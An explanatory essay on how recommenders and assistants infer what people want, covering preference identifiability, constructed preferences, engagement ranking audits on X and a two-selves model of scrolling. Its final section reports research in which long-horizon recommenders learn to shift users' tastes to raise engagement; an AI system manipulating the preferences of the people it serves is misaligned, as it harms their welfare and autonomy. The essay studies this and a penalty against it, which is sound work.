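# Decision support and automated optimisation when a system cannot observe what a person wants

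## Why a person's preferences cannot be read off their behaviour

Recommender systems, digital assistants and automated negotiators act for people whose wishes they cannot observe. They have only a record of clicks, answers and choices. A designer can have the system estimate what the person wants and take the best action by that estimate (automated optimisation), or have it supply information and suggestions while the person chooses (decision support). Both approaches must deal with the difference between what people do and what they want, which economists and psychologists have argued about for decades.

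Joan opens a short-video app at half past ten in the evening, meaning to watch for ten minutes, but she watches until midnight and regrets it the next morning. Anyone with access to the app's logs would infer that she prefers short videos to an hour and a half of sleep. This is her revealed preference, which is inferred from behaviour such as clicks, watch time or purchases. If someone asks her, she says that she would like to watch less, and more cooking than gossip; these are her stated preferences. Her intrinsic preferences, which some writers call "true preferences", are what she wants for its own sake or would endorse on reflection. Nobody records these, and they may differ from what she says, because people adjust their answers to sound better and answer differently when the question changes.

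*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) describes infinite scrolling on platforms such as TikTok as a source of both prolonged use and later regret. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a field study of 1,445 social media sessions, found the highest average regret on YouTube and TikTok (3.80 and 3.61 on the study's scale) and the lowest on LinkedIn (1.70). Session length correlated only weakly with regret (0.20), while the gap between the time people had meant to spend and the time they spent correlated more strongly (0.48). An app can measure the length of a session to the second, but it has no record of how long the person meant to stay. The participants reported the gap themselves, however, and people who regretted a session may well have exaggerated it.

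*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) offers a reason why the logs are biased in one direction. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A model that learns to predict clicks and views therefore learns mostly about these reactions. The paper is a theoretical argument with no new experiment, but it is consistent with the regret figures.

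Systems also differ in how much they do before the person has a say. With decision support, Joan acts and the system only informs, suggests or narrows the options. She can veto it by ignoring it. A pop-up that interrupts scrolling is about the simplest case. In a seven-day field study, Meinhardt and colleagues compared a pop-up with two gentler interventions that added visual or haptic friction step by step, and the pop-up worked best for highly impulsive participants. Delegation lets the system do more. Joan might authorise an assistant to book a holiday within a budget without approving each step. Her veto then lies in the limits she set beforehand and her power to take the authority back. Automated optimisation goes furthest, because the system fixes or estimates an objective and selects whatever scores highest. An autoplaying feed starts the next clip without asking, and Joan can only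 swipe it away after it has started.

The distinction between advice and automation is not sharp. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built an assistant that proposes actions the person can reject, and a hybrid that can also act directly. They classify a system as automation if it infers a goal from the person's commands and then pursues that goal, because it need not carry out the commands themselves. They also note that a system unsure of the reward function (the rule that scores how good each outcome is for the person) has to be more cautious when it acts than when it advises, because nobody is there to stop a bad action.

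### One behaviour, many explanations

A good enough estimate of a person's reward function would remove most of the difficulty, but a system cannot get one from behaviour alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a person's behaviour does not determine a unique reward function, and that favouring simple explanations does not solve this problem.

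The model divides a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and lapses. The behaviour is a policy, π, which gives the person's action in every situation. An observer knows π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

Suppose that a man finds cake in the kitchen every evening and eats it. At least four pairs fit.

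| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for abstaining | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes cake | +1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| He wants to abstain but is weak-willed | −1 | 0 | Gives in to whatever is within reach |
| He wants to abstain and is perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| He does not care | 0 | 0 | Repeats yesterday's routine |

All four predict the same empty plate but call for different help. A helper who believes the first buys more cake. If the second is true, the man loses one unit of what he cares about each time a purchase leads him to eat another slice.

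Every behaviour is compatible with every reward function. To prove this, take any policy π and any reward function R, and let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. Each explanation of a behaviour also has an opposite that fits equally well. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R, so that −p applied to −R gives p(R). A person who pursues a goal competently therefore acts exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and is as bad at achieving it as the first person is good.

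Watching a person for longer, or in more situations, would not reveal what they want, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They illustrate the point with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house that only four tens can beat, Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. These explanations give Alice exactly opposite reward functions, and the call fits both. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but reply that this test relies on the observer's own assumptions about how she reasons.

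*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay that follows up the theorem, compares the rival explanations of the man's behaviour to two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data can distinguish the theories, and a physicist can use either to make predictions. For a helper, however, the choice between explanations matters, because they predict the same behaviour but have different implications for what would be good for the man.

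Scientists usually break ties by choosing the simpler hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. On that measure, the empty account (no goals, and a planner that just does what the man does) is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself, and no explanation can be much shorter than that. A believable account must specify more, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price this man will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. Simplicity therefore favours the empty account. The shortness of the empty account is a theorem, given a reasonable programming language, but the greater length of every believable account is a conjecture with qualitative support. Even without that conjecture, simplicity cannot distinguish a man's goals from their opposites, because flipping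 the signs of both the goals and the planner adds almost nothing to the program.

How much this could worsen a helper's performance is less clear. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, the paper shows that whatever a helper does, some reward function exists under which its shortfall is at least half of the largest possible. That is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, including absurd ones, so it does not predict how badly a real system such as a film recommender will do in ordinary use.

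To infer preferences from behaviour, the designer has to add an assumption that the data do not supply, either about how the person chooses (the planner) or about what they want (the reward function). The usual assumption is noisy rationality, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses at length. Under this assumption, the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β · E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β runs from zero (random choice) to infinity (always the best option). If a man who is offered cake every evening eats it nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so β times the difference in expected utility equals ln 9, about 2.2, and eating the cake has the higher expected utility. He might instead prefer to refuse the cake but be weak-willed, and the assumption excludes this explanation even though no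 observation refuted it. Many real biases lead people to make the same mistake repeatedly, but the formula only allows for random mistakes.

Other researchers write particular biases into the planner, such as short-sighted planning or an exaggerated pull towards immediate rewards, and infer the bias and the preferences together. This again allows for the possibility that the man is weak-willed. It works for the biases that are included, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about those left out. They prefer to assume resource rationality, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. Under this assumption, decisions made after longer deliberation count for more. If the man leaves cake off his shopping list on Sunday but eats cake a colleague gave him on Wednesday night, the shopping list is the better guide to what he wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that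 this approach may avoid the identification problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann, who had considered related ideas, thought them extremely hard to carry out.

A designer might also decide to believe what people say about their own lapses, as we do with friends. This too is an assumption, and a shaky one, because people's judgements of their own values shift with details as trivial as the order of the questions. Still, it seems common sense that Joan's regret is evidence of something.

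### Preferences that form during the choice

All of this assumes that a definite reward function exists and is merely hidden. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews a line of psychological experiments that casts doubt on that too. In the best known, players on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas faced pairs of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. In one pair, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both bets were worth nine chips on average. When players chose between the two, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the long shot, and so did 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet.

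The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections to the finding that people can choose one bet over another yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. They designed a study to meet those objections and still found the reversals. Part of the explanation seems to be that a price and a payoff are both sums of money, so naming a price draws attention to the payoff. When experimenters replaced cash with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

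In "The Construction of Preference", Slovic concludes that people often form a preference while answering a question, and that the preference depends partly on how they are asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic's later book of the same title describes people using whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. This is a problem for systems that use elicitation (finding out preferences by asking questions or offering comparisons) to overcome the limits of behavioural data. In one study, 67% of respondents chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen that programme. A planning tool's recommendation could therefore depend on whether it asks people to choose between programmes or to fill in a figure that makes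 them equally attractive.

In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' philosophical account, people judge options by several values and form a preference by trying to weigh those values against one another. Sometimes the weighing fails. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equal. A single reward function cannot represent this, so an optimiser that needs a number for each option will assign one, implying a preference or an indifference that the person may never have held.

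Decision support has this problem too. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's work on medical consent, where patients once delegated decisions to the physician but now share them, with the physician as expert adviser. If patients form their preferences while the physician explains and frames the options, the physician helps shape the preferences they then act on. MacLean concludes that the conversation has to be longer and more interactive than usual, and that the physician should influence it knowingly without dominating it.

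### Where people do know what they want

Still, most people know how they take their coffee, and a café that remembers helps them. The evidence for constructed preferences comes largely from complex or unfamiliar choices, such as Slovic's examples of gambles, jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Even the reversals between bets eventually disappeared in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The experiments do not show whether people discovered what they had wanted all along or learned to be consistent under pressure.

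Simon and colleagues (2008) found that preferences shifted while people were making a decision, then returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within fifteen minutes in another. The shift supports the view that people construct preferences as they decide, but the return suggests that there was something stable to go back to. A system might find it by measuring preferences when people weren't making a decision.

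The identification theorem also leaves room for estimating preferences from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about one another's wishes and lapses, which they can do only because they share assumptions they did not learn from observation. If a designer can write down enough of those assumptions, it may be possible to infer preferences from the data. De Peuter and Kaski cite work by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which a bias even made behaviour more informative about the reward function, though a wrong model of the bias led to poor inference. The case for estimating preferences is therefore strongest where the choice is familiar, the person soon learns how it turned out, and the designer has good grounds for the assumed link between wanting and doing. Joan's scrolling is familiar, but the designer lacks good grounds for assuming that it reflects what she wants,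 since she may have a stable wish to be asleep by eleven.

Four questions help in comparing systems that face this problem:

1. **What does the system treat as the objective?** It may be watch time, as in a feed ranked by engagement, or an answer to a survey, or a reward function still under estimation. It may also leave the person's actual goals out altogether: Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, regard human goals as changing and impossible to identify, and propose that a system protect people's ability to reach many possible ones.
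2. **What evidence can change it?** Joan's regret comes the next morning, when the app is closed. Unless someone asks her about it, the estimate stays as it was.
3. **Who makes the final choice?** A person who can formally refuse may have only a second in which to do so, or may never learn that there was a choice.
4. **What happens when the estimate is wrong?** Joan can dismiss a bad suggestion at once. A bad automatic choice may cost her the evening, and the log of that evening then counts as further evidence that she enjoyed it.

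## Feeds ranked by engagement on Twitter and X

X, formerly Twitter, offers its users two feeds. The Following tab shows posts from accounts they follow. The For You tab shows posts that a ranking algorithm selects and orders for each user. The For You tab is an example of automated optimisation, and users who dislike the result can only scroll past a post or change tabs.

The algorithm scores each post by a forecast of engagement, which covers likes, replies, reposts and similar reactions. To compute it, the ranker first estimates from past behaviour how likely this particular user is to react to a post in each of several ways. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, count ten types of reaction in Twitter's ranker as of April 2023, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering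 on a tweet for at least two minutes. The ranker then multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(repost) × P(repost) + w(reply) × P(reply) + …

Code that Twitter published in 2023 could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like (cited in Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*).

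Suppose Joan also uses X, and either of two posts could appear at the top of her feed. In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a repost 2 and a reply 27.

| Post | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score | Does Joan want more like it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's recipe for lentil soup | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.27 = 0.53 | Yes |
| A stranger's insult to people who vote as she does | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 + 0.02 + 1.35 = 1.39 | No |

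Joan is ten times as likely to like the recipe as the insult, but the insult ranks first because she has a one in twenty chance of replying to it. If a reply had a weight below 5.5, the recipe would rank first. Her opinion of the two posts, in the last column, has no effect on either score.

According to Milli and colleagues, many platforms already collect some opinions of that kind through short surveys and "show less" buttons, and use them in their rankings. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of X's more recent code, lists mutes and blocks among the signals the ranker uses. But people react to posts far more often than they answer surveys, so engagement still dominates.

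### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Some people choose to follow angry accounts, so an angry feed does not prove that the ranker is at fault. Milli and colleagues therefore compared each user's algorithmic feed with a chronological one. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a crowd-working site and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets in each user's algorithmic feed, hiding them behind an overlay so that nobody read them early. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that each user followed.

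Participants then rated all of these tweets, about twenty each, in random order. They judged which emotions the author expressed and which they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether its author was hostile to the other side. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them more tweets like the one they had rated. Without this last question, the comparison would have been hard to interpret, because someone who follows a columnist may prefer her angriest tweets, and a ranker that selects those tweets is then giving that person what they want.

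The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table gives the main differences in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the ratings varied within the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
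| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 SD |
| Authors' hostility to their political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Of the political tweets that the ranker picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey, with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankers for whether users come back.

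The ratings reflect less badly on the ranker than the anger figures do. Participants slightly preferred the ranker's choices overall, and preferred the chronological ones only among political tweets. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the platform, but by the participants' ratings, that extra time brought them very little that they valued more.

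The sample was younger than Twitter's users in a national election survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and leaned further towards the Democrats. Rating twenty tweets one by one is also unlike scrolling, where people skip most of what they see. The ranker also influences the chronological feed, because people follow accounts that the ranker has shown them. In a field experiment on X that Nature Asia summarises, users assigned to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and going back to the chronological feed did little to change whom they followed.

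Milli and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to rank tweets by what people say they want. They gave each tweet 1 point for a "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for a "no", and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's own selection. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in Twitter's selection. A feed like this could become an echo chamber, where people mostly see opinions they already hold.

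This was an exploratory analysis of a feed that nobody used, and the feed could only reorder about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement ranker had picked. Readers might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. The first version broke ties at random, and the researchers also tried one that used hostility to break them. This second version contained much less hostility and did not show people more of their own side. The tie-breaker adds an objective that the designer chose instead of the users, although it only applies where users' answers leave a tie.

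By contrast, an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found that engagement ranking increased people's exposure to others of their own race or religion, and that ranking by stated preferences reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may differ from racial and religious loyalty because it is partly deliberate. If so, a system that follows people's considered preferences will sometimes give them a one-sided feed.

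### Stated values and the weight on replies

Epstein and colleagues asked people about their values in general, whereas Milli and colleagues had asked about single tweets. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They compared the users' values with those expressed in their feeds, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected each person's Following and For You feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the posts. For each value, the researchers estimated how much its presence in a post from a followed account changed the post's chance of appearing in For You.

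They compared these results with each person's values by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The posts in people's Following feeds, which came from accounts they had chosen, matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranker promoted from those posts ran slightly against people's own, with a correlation of −0.15.

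The mismatch was mostly among Democrats (−0.23, against −0.04 among Republicans). In a preregistered replication the figures were −0.20 and +0.04, so for Republicans the ranking was nearly unrelated to their values. The ranker tended to promote posts that expressed conformity to rules, societal security and tradition, and to demote those that expressed caring and dependability.

Epstein and colleagues think that replies may explain the mismatch. For 24 hours after collecting the feeds, the extension recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to. Likes and reposts correlated with people's values, at between 0.22 and 0.41. The correlation for replies was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, which suggests that people often reply to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but they would supply about two-thirds of the weighted total if each counted 27 times as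 much as any other reaction. A ranker trained with that weighting would show Democrats more posts that they argue with, and their further replies would increase the mismatch.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The analysis of individual reactions covered 961 reactions from 149 people, and only 6.8% of them, about 65, were replies. Nobody tested how changing the weight on replies would affect the feed, and the researchers call for a causal test. Stanford University's news story about the paper, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, overstates the findings when it says users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. Likes and reposts made up more than nine-tenths of the recorded reactions, and they tended to go to posts that fitted people's values.

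The team has also built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values, much like the controls in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025). Epstein warns, however, that it could do little more than reflect personal tastes.

### Two selves and one session log

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that a platform that aims only to make its users happy can still make them worse off if it can observe only how long they stay. Their model leaves out advertising sales, which give companies an obvious reason to keep people scrolling.

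In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and would like to stop at a sensible point. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if that item is tempting, the impulsive self moves on to the next one before the reflective self can decide anything. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to eating crisps from a bowl at a party. A host who sees the empty bowl and refills it may not be helping the guest, although refilling the salad would be fine.

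Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that she is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item tempts the impulsive self into another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

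After each item there is a probability of 1 − q that the reflective self has had enough, so she wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a six. Each of those items gives her a net gain of v − W. Then she would like to leave, but she can't until an item fails to tempt her. The probability of at least one extra item is p, of at least two p², and so on, and the sum p + p² + p³ + … equals p/(1 − p). Each extra item costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the two parts of the session together gives

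session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The term p/(1 − p) lengthens the session and lowers welfare. If the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else, engagement rises and the user is worse off. For Joan, let v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness p | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
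| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

At p = 10/11 her sessions reach 15 items and her welfare is zero. Beyond that point she expects opening the app to leave her worse off, so she stops using it. The platform's engineers would see her engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero. When they can vary only moreishness, engagement is always highest at the setting where the user's welfare is zero.

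Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the content had no moreishness but held Joan's interest for longer, with q = 8/9, her sessions would average nine items and her welfare would be 18. Her sessions also average nine items in the third row of the table, but her welfare there is 6.

Moreishness isn't always bad either, because tempting items are often better. Suppose v = 3 + p. Joan's welfare then peaks at about 11.5, when p is roughly 0.55. Her sessions are longest at about p = 0.94, where she consumes nearly twenty items and again gains nothing. A platform that began with dull content would be right to follow engagement for a while, but it couldn't tell from session lengths when to stop.

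Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed is not the best one for the user, it is either more moreish or holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second case can occur without any temptation. If a good tutorial has v = 5 and q = 0.5, she watches two videos and gains 8. With a padded tutorial that has v = 2 and q = 0.8, she watches five videos and gains 5.

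They also prove that engagement is a safe target when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Suppose Joan is tempted by at most one item in twenty on any available feed, average values all lie within 0.05 of 3, and she stays for about five items on the best feed. Their bound then limits her welfare loss from engagement ranking to about 0.7 out of about 10.

The model may also explain why interruptions such as the pop-ups that Meinhardt and colleagues tested might help. A break works like an item with no value and no temptation. If one in ten items on average in the feed with p = 0.9 were a break that left Joan's interest unchanged, her sessions would shorten from 14 items to about 10, including breaks, and her welfare would rise from 1 to about 5. Breaks would have little effect in a feed that was not already moreish.

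This work is theoretical, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot identify preferences still applies to it. To fill that gap, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones and that impulses get in the way. Anyone who thinks an evening of silly videos is worth having because it is fun will object to that assumption.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people want in the moment with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the in-the-moment recommendations and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

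### Gains from personalised ranking

Where choices are a better guide to what people want, personalised ranking can help them. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, used data from a large randomised experiment at an online retailer. Some shoppers saw products in a personalised order, and others saw them ranked uniformly by sales. Personalisation led shoppers to search and buy more.

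More searching could reflect interest or frustration, so the purchase figures alone don't show whether shoppers gained. Donnelly and colleagues fitted a model of how people search and used it to estimate consumer surplus, which is shoppers' gain by their own valuations. Surplus rose, even though the algorithm gave some weight to the retailer's profit. The researchers argue that retailers in general may have reason to rank in the customer's interest, because doing so keeps customers and pays off in the long run. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes the gains in this experiment as substantial but unevenly distributed.

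A theoretical paper, *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025), explains where such gains come from. A public ranking shows everyone which items are good, and personalisation adds which ones suit a particular person. Both kinds of information help with digital content, where any number of people can have the same item. For scarce goods such as rented flats, a public ranking leads everyone to pursue the same few, and average welfare does not rise in the paper's basic model. Personalisation still helps, because it spreads demand by matching people to different flats.

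By that reasoning, social media feeds should be ideal for personalisation because they are digital content. Kleinberg and colleagues would agree if people's reflective selves were in control. A shopper who buys a lamp pays for it and has to live with it, so she has a reason to stop and think that someone replying to an insult doesn't have. The surplus estimate also relies on deliberate choice, since it infers what products are worth to people from how they search and buy. It is good evidence about shopping to the extent that people shop deliberately, but weak evidence about what Joan wants from her feed at midnight.

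The result may not apply to every kind of recommendation, even outside social media. Uğurel and Yabe point out that a shopper can often return a product, while someone who crosses town to a disappointing restaurant cannot recover the time or fuel. A ranker trained on which restaurants people visit cannot tell whether they would have been happier at a nearby café. They propose that a system should recommend nothing, or suggest something safer, unless it is confident enough that the outing will be worth the trip.

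### Surveys as a check on engagement

The case against engagement ranking depends heavily on surveys. Economists have long trusted choices more than survey answers, partly because answers may not predict what people do. In Milli and colleagues' audit, people gave up nothing by turning down an angry tweet, and they may have tired of the questions, although the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. A reader might also say she doesn't want hostile political tweets and still be glad to know what her opponents are saying. Slovic's experiments suggest that a differently worded question could have produced a different feed. The drop of 0.18 SD for political tweets is therefore evidence about intrinsic preferences rather than a direct measurement.

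Return visits offer one way to test the surveys. In the two-selves model, the impulsive self prolongs a session but the reflective self decides whether to begin one, so return visits should reveal more about considered preferences than time spent does. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. They also cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much they liked and shared. Both findings suggest that survey answers at least partly reflect what people want, and that acting on them need not drive users away. However, the workshop's conclusion is an industry consensus, and many people open an app out of habit, so a return visit may not reflect a considered preference.

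Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check whether engagement is a safe target. Platforms collect far too few survey answers to rank every post by them, but they may have enough for this check. If people report more satisfaction after longer sessions, the company can go on optimising engagement. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish, and the company could help people to stop.

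The platform could also ask users how long they had meant to stay. In the model, the actual session exceeds the intended one by p/(1 − p), which depends only on moreishness. In *Before You Scroll Again*, this gap was more closely related to regret than session length was. Kleinberg and colleagues advise against simply minimising the gap, since a person who never opens the app has none. In the example where tempting items were also better, Joan was best off when she overshot her intended session by a little more than one item.

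## Recommenders that change what their users prefer

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the two selves, a user's tastes stay fixed while the platform decides what to show, but real tastes change, partly because of what people watch. A change in a user's tastes caused by a recommender's choices is called an induced preference shift. A recommender that plans far enough ahead can raise its score by causing one.

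Suppose a feed shows Joan either cooking or gossip on each of two evenings. It is designed to maximise her engagement, measured here in invented units. She starts as a cooking fan, but one evening of gossip turns her into a gossip fan.

| | Engagement with cooking | Engagement with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Joan as a cooking fan | 5 | 3 |
| Joan as a gossip fan | 2 | 9 |

Showing Joan cooking on both evenings scores 5 + 5 = 10. Showing her gossip on both scores 3 + 9 = 12, because by the second evening she has come to like it. The mixed plans score 8 (cooking first) and 5 (gossip first). A feed that maximises each evening's score separately shows cooking both times, since 5 is more than 3. A feed that maximises the two-evening total shows gossip both times, although by Joan's original taste that plan is worth only 3 + 3 = 6.

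A recommender can learn to change its users' preferences without anyone programming it to. Some companies train recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a long-run score, and changing what users prefer may be one way to raise that score. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some tastes raise the score more than others. A platform may have more content to suit them, and strong tastes may bring more engagement than weak ones. Lerman adds that users' altered behaviour becomes new training data, so small early differences can grow.

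Over a long horizon, even a slight increase in reward is enough to favour shifting a user's taste. If Joan gave the feed 5.1 an evening as a gossip fan, instead of 9, shifting her taste would lose 2 on the first evening and gain 0.1 on each later one, breaking even after 21 evenings. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this for a simple setting with two possible reward functions and an irreversible shift between them. An optimiser with a long enough horizon will cause the shift if the average reward is higher afterwards.

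Shortening the planning horizon is only a partial remedy. Clickbait attracts clicks now but reduces trust later, so a system that optimises only one step ahead will use it. A system with a longer horizon may not, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

### Simulated users and "safe" shifts

In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues tried to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before a company deployed it. They tested the method on simulated users because researchers can't directly observe real people's preferences to check the estimates.

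Each simulated user had a taste, represented as a direction on a circle, and engaged more with items closer to it. Users chose items using the exponential formula from noisy rationality. After each round, they shifted their tastes towards what they expected the feed to offer, weighing how easily a new taste would be satisfied against the taste they already had. The researchers also made users' choices less random when their tastes were near either of two points on the circle, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving users' tastes there.

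The researchers then trained a neural network on 7,500 ten-step interaction histories to infer users' tastes from the items they saw and chose. It predicted the next step almost as well as a benchmark that used the exact model of how tastes changed. The researchers could therefore simulate a new recommender with the network and estimate how it would change users' tastes.

To decide which shifts were worrying, the researchers defined "safe" ones and treated large departures from them as suspect. Their baselines were the user's initial taste and the taste the user would have developed with a feed of random items, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Under the random feed, tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted away from the region where the trained recommenders pushed them.

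The researchers used each baseline taste, as well as the current one, to score the items people chose. They also trained penalised recommenders to maximise the three scores together, with equal weight.

| Recommender | Score by current taste | Score by initial taste | Score by "natural" taste | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
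| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, but its users got nothing of value by their original tastes. With the penalty, users did get value by those tastes, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this loss slight, but it is about 30%, which a company would notice. The penalised system unsurprisingly leads in the last column, because it was trained to maximise that sum.

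These figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. When the researchers trained recommenders on the learned model instead, as a company with only logs would have to, the penalised system still scored far higher (15.52 against 3.36). The learned model overestimated the unpenalised system's score at 7.17, but it ranked the two systems correctly.

The simulation shows that the incentive can lead a recommender to manipulate users' preferences, and that a penalty can counteract this. It cannot show how often such manipulation happens, because the researchers deliberately chose a setting that rewarded it. They also warn that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

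### Evidence from real people

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), a mathematical study, reviews earlier work with real users. In one of these studies, a recommender offered people a narrower range of films over time, yet those who followed its recommendations had a positive experience. In the field experiment on X described earlier, the ranked feed had a lasting effect on whom people followed.

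The clearest evidence of changed preferences comes from chatbots. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After exclusions, 944 people had a five-minute text conversation. Participants rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose one in future, including those who had asked for a human.

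In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. Some of them may have learned that chatbots were better listeners than they had thought. Carroll and colleagues concede that it seems strange to call a change in belief a change in what someone wants, though existing methods for learning preferences rarely separate the two.

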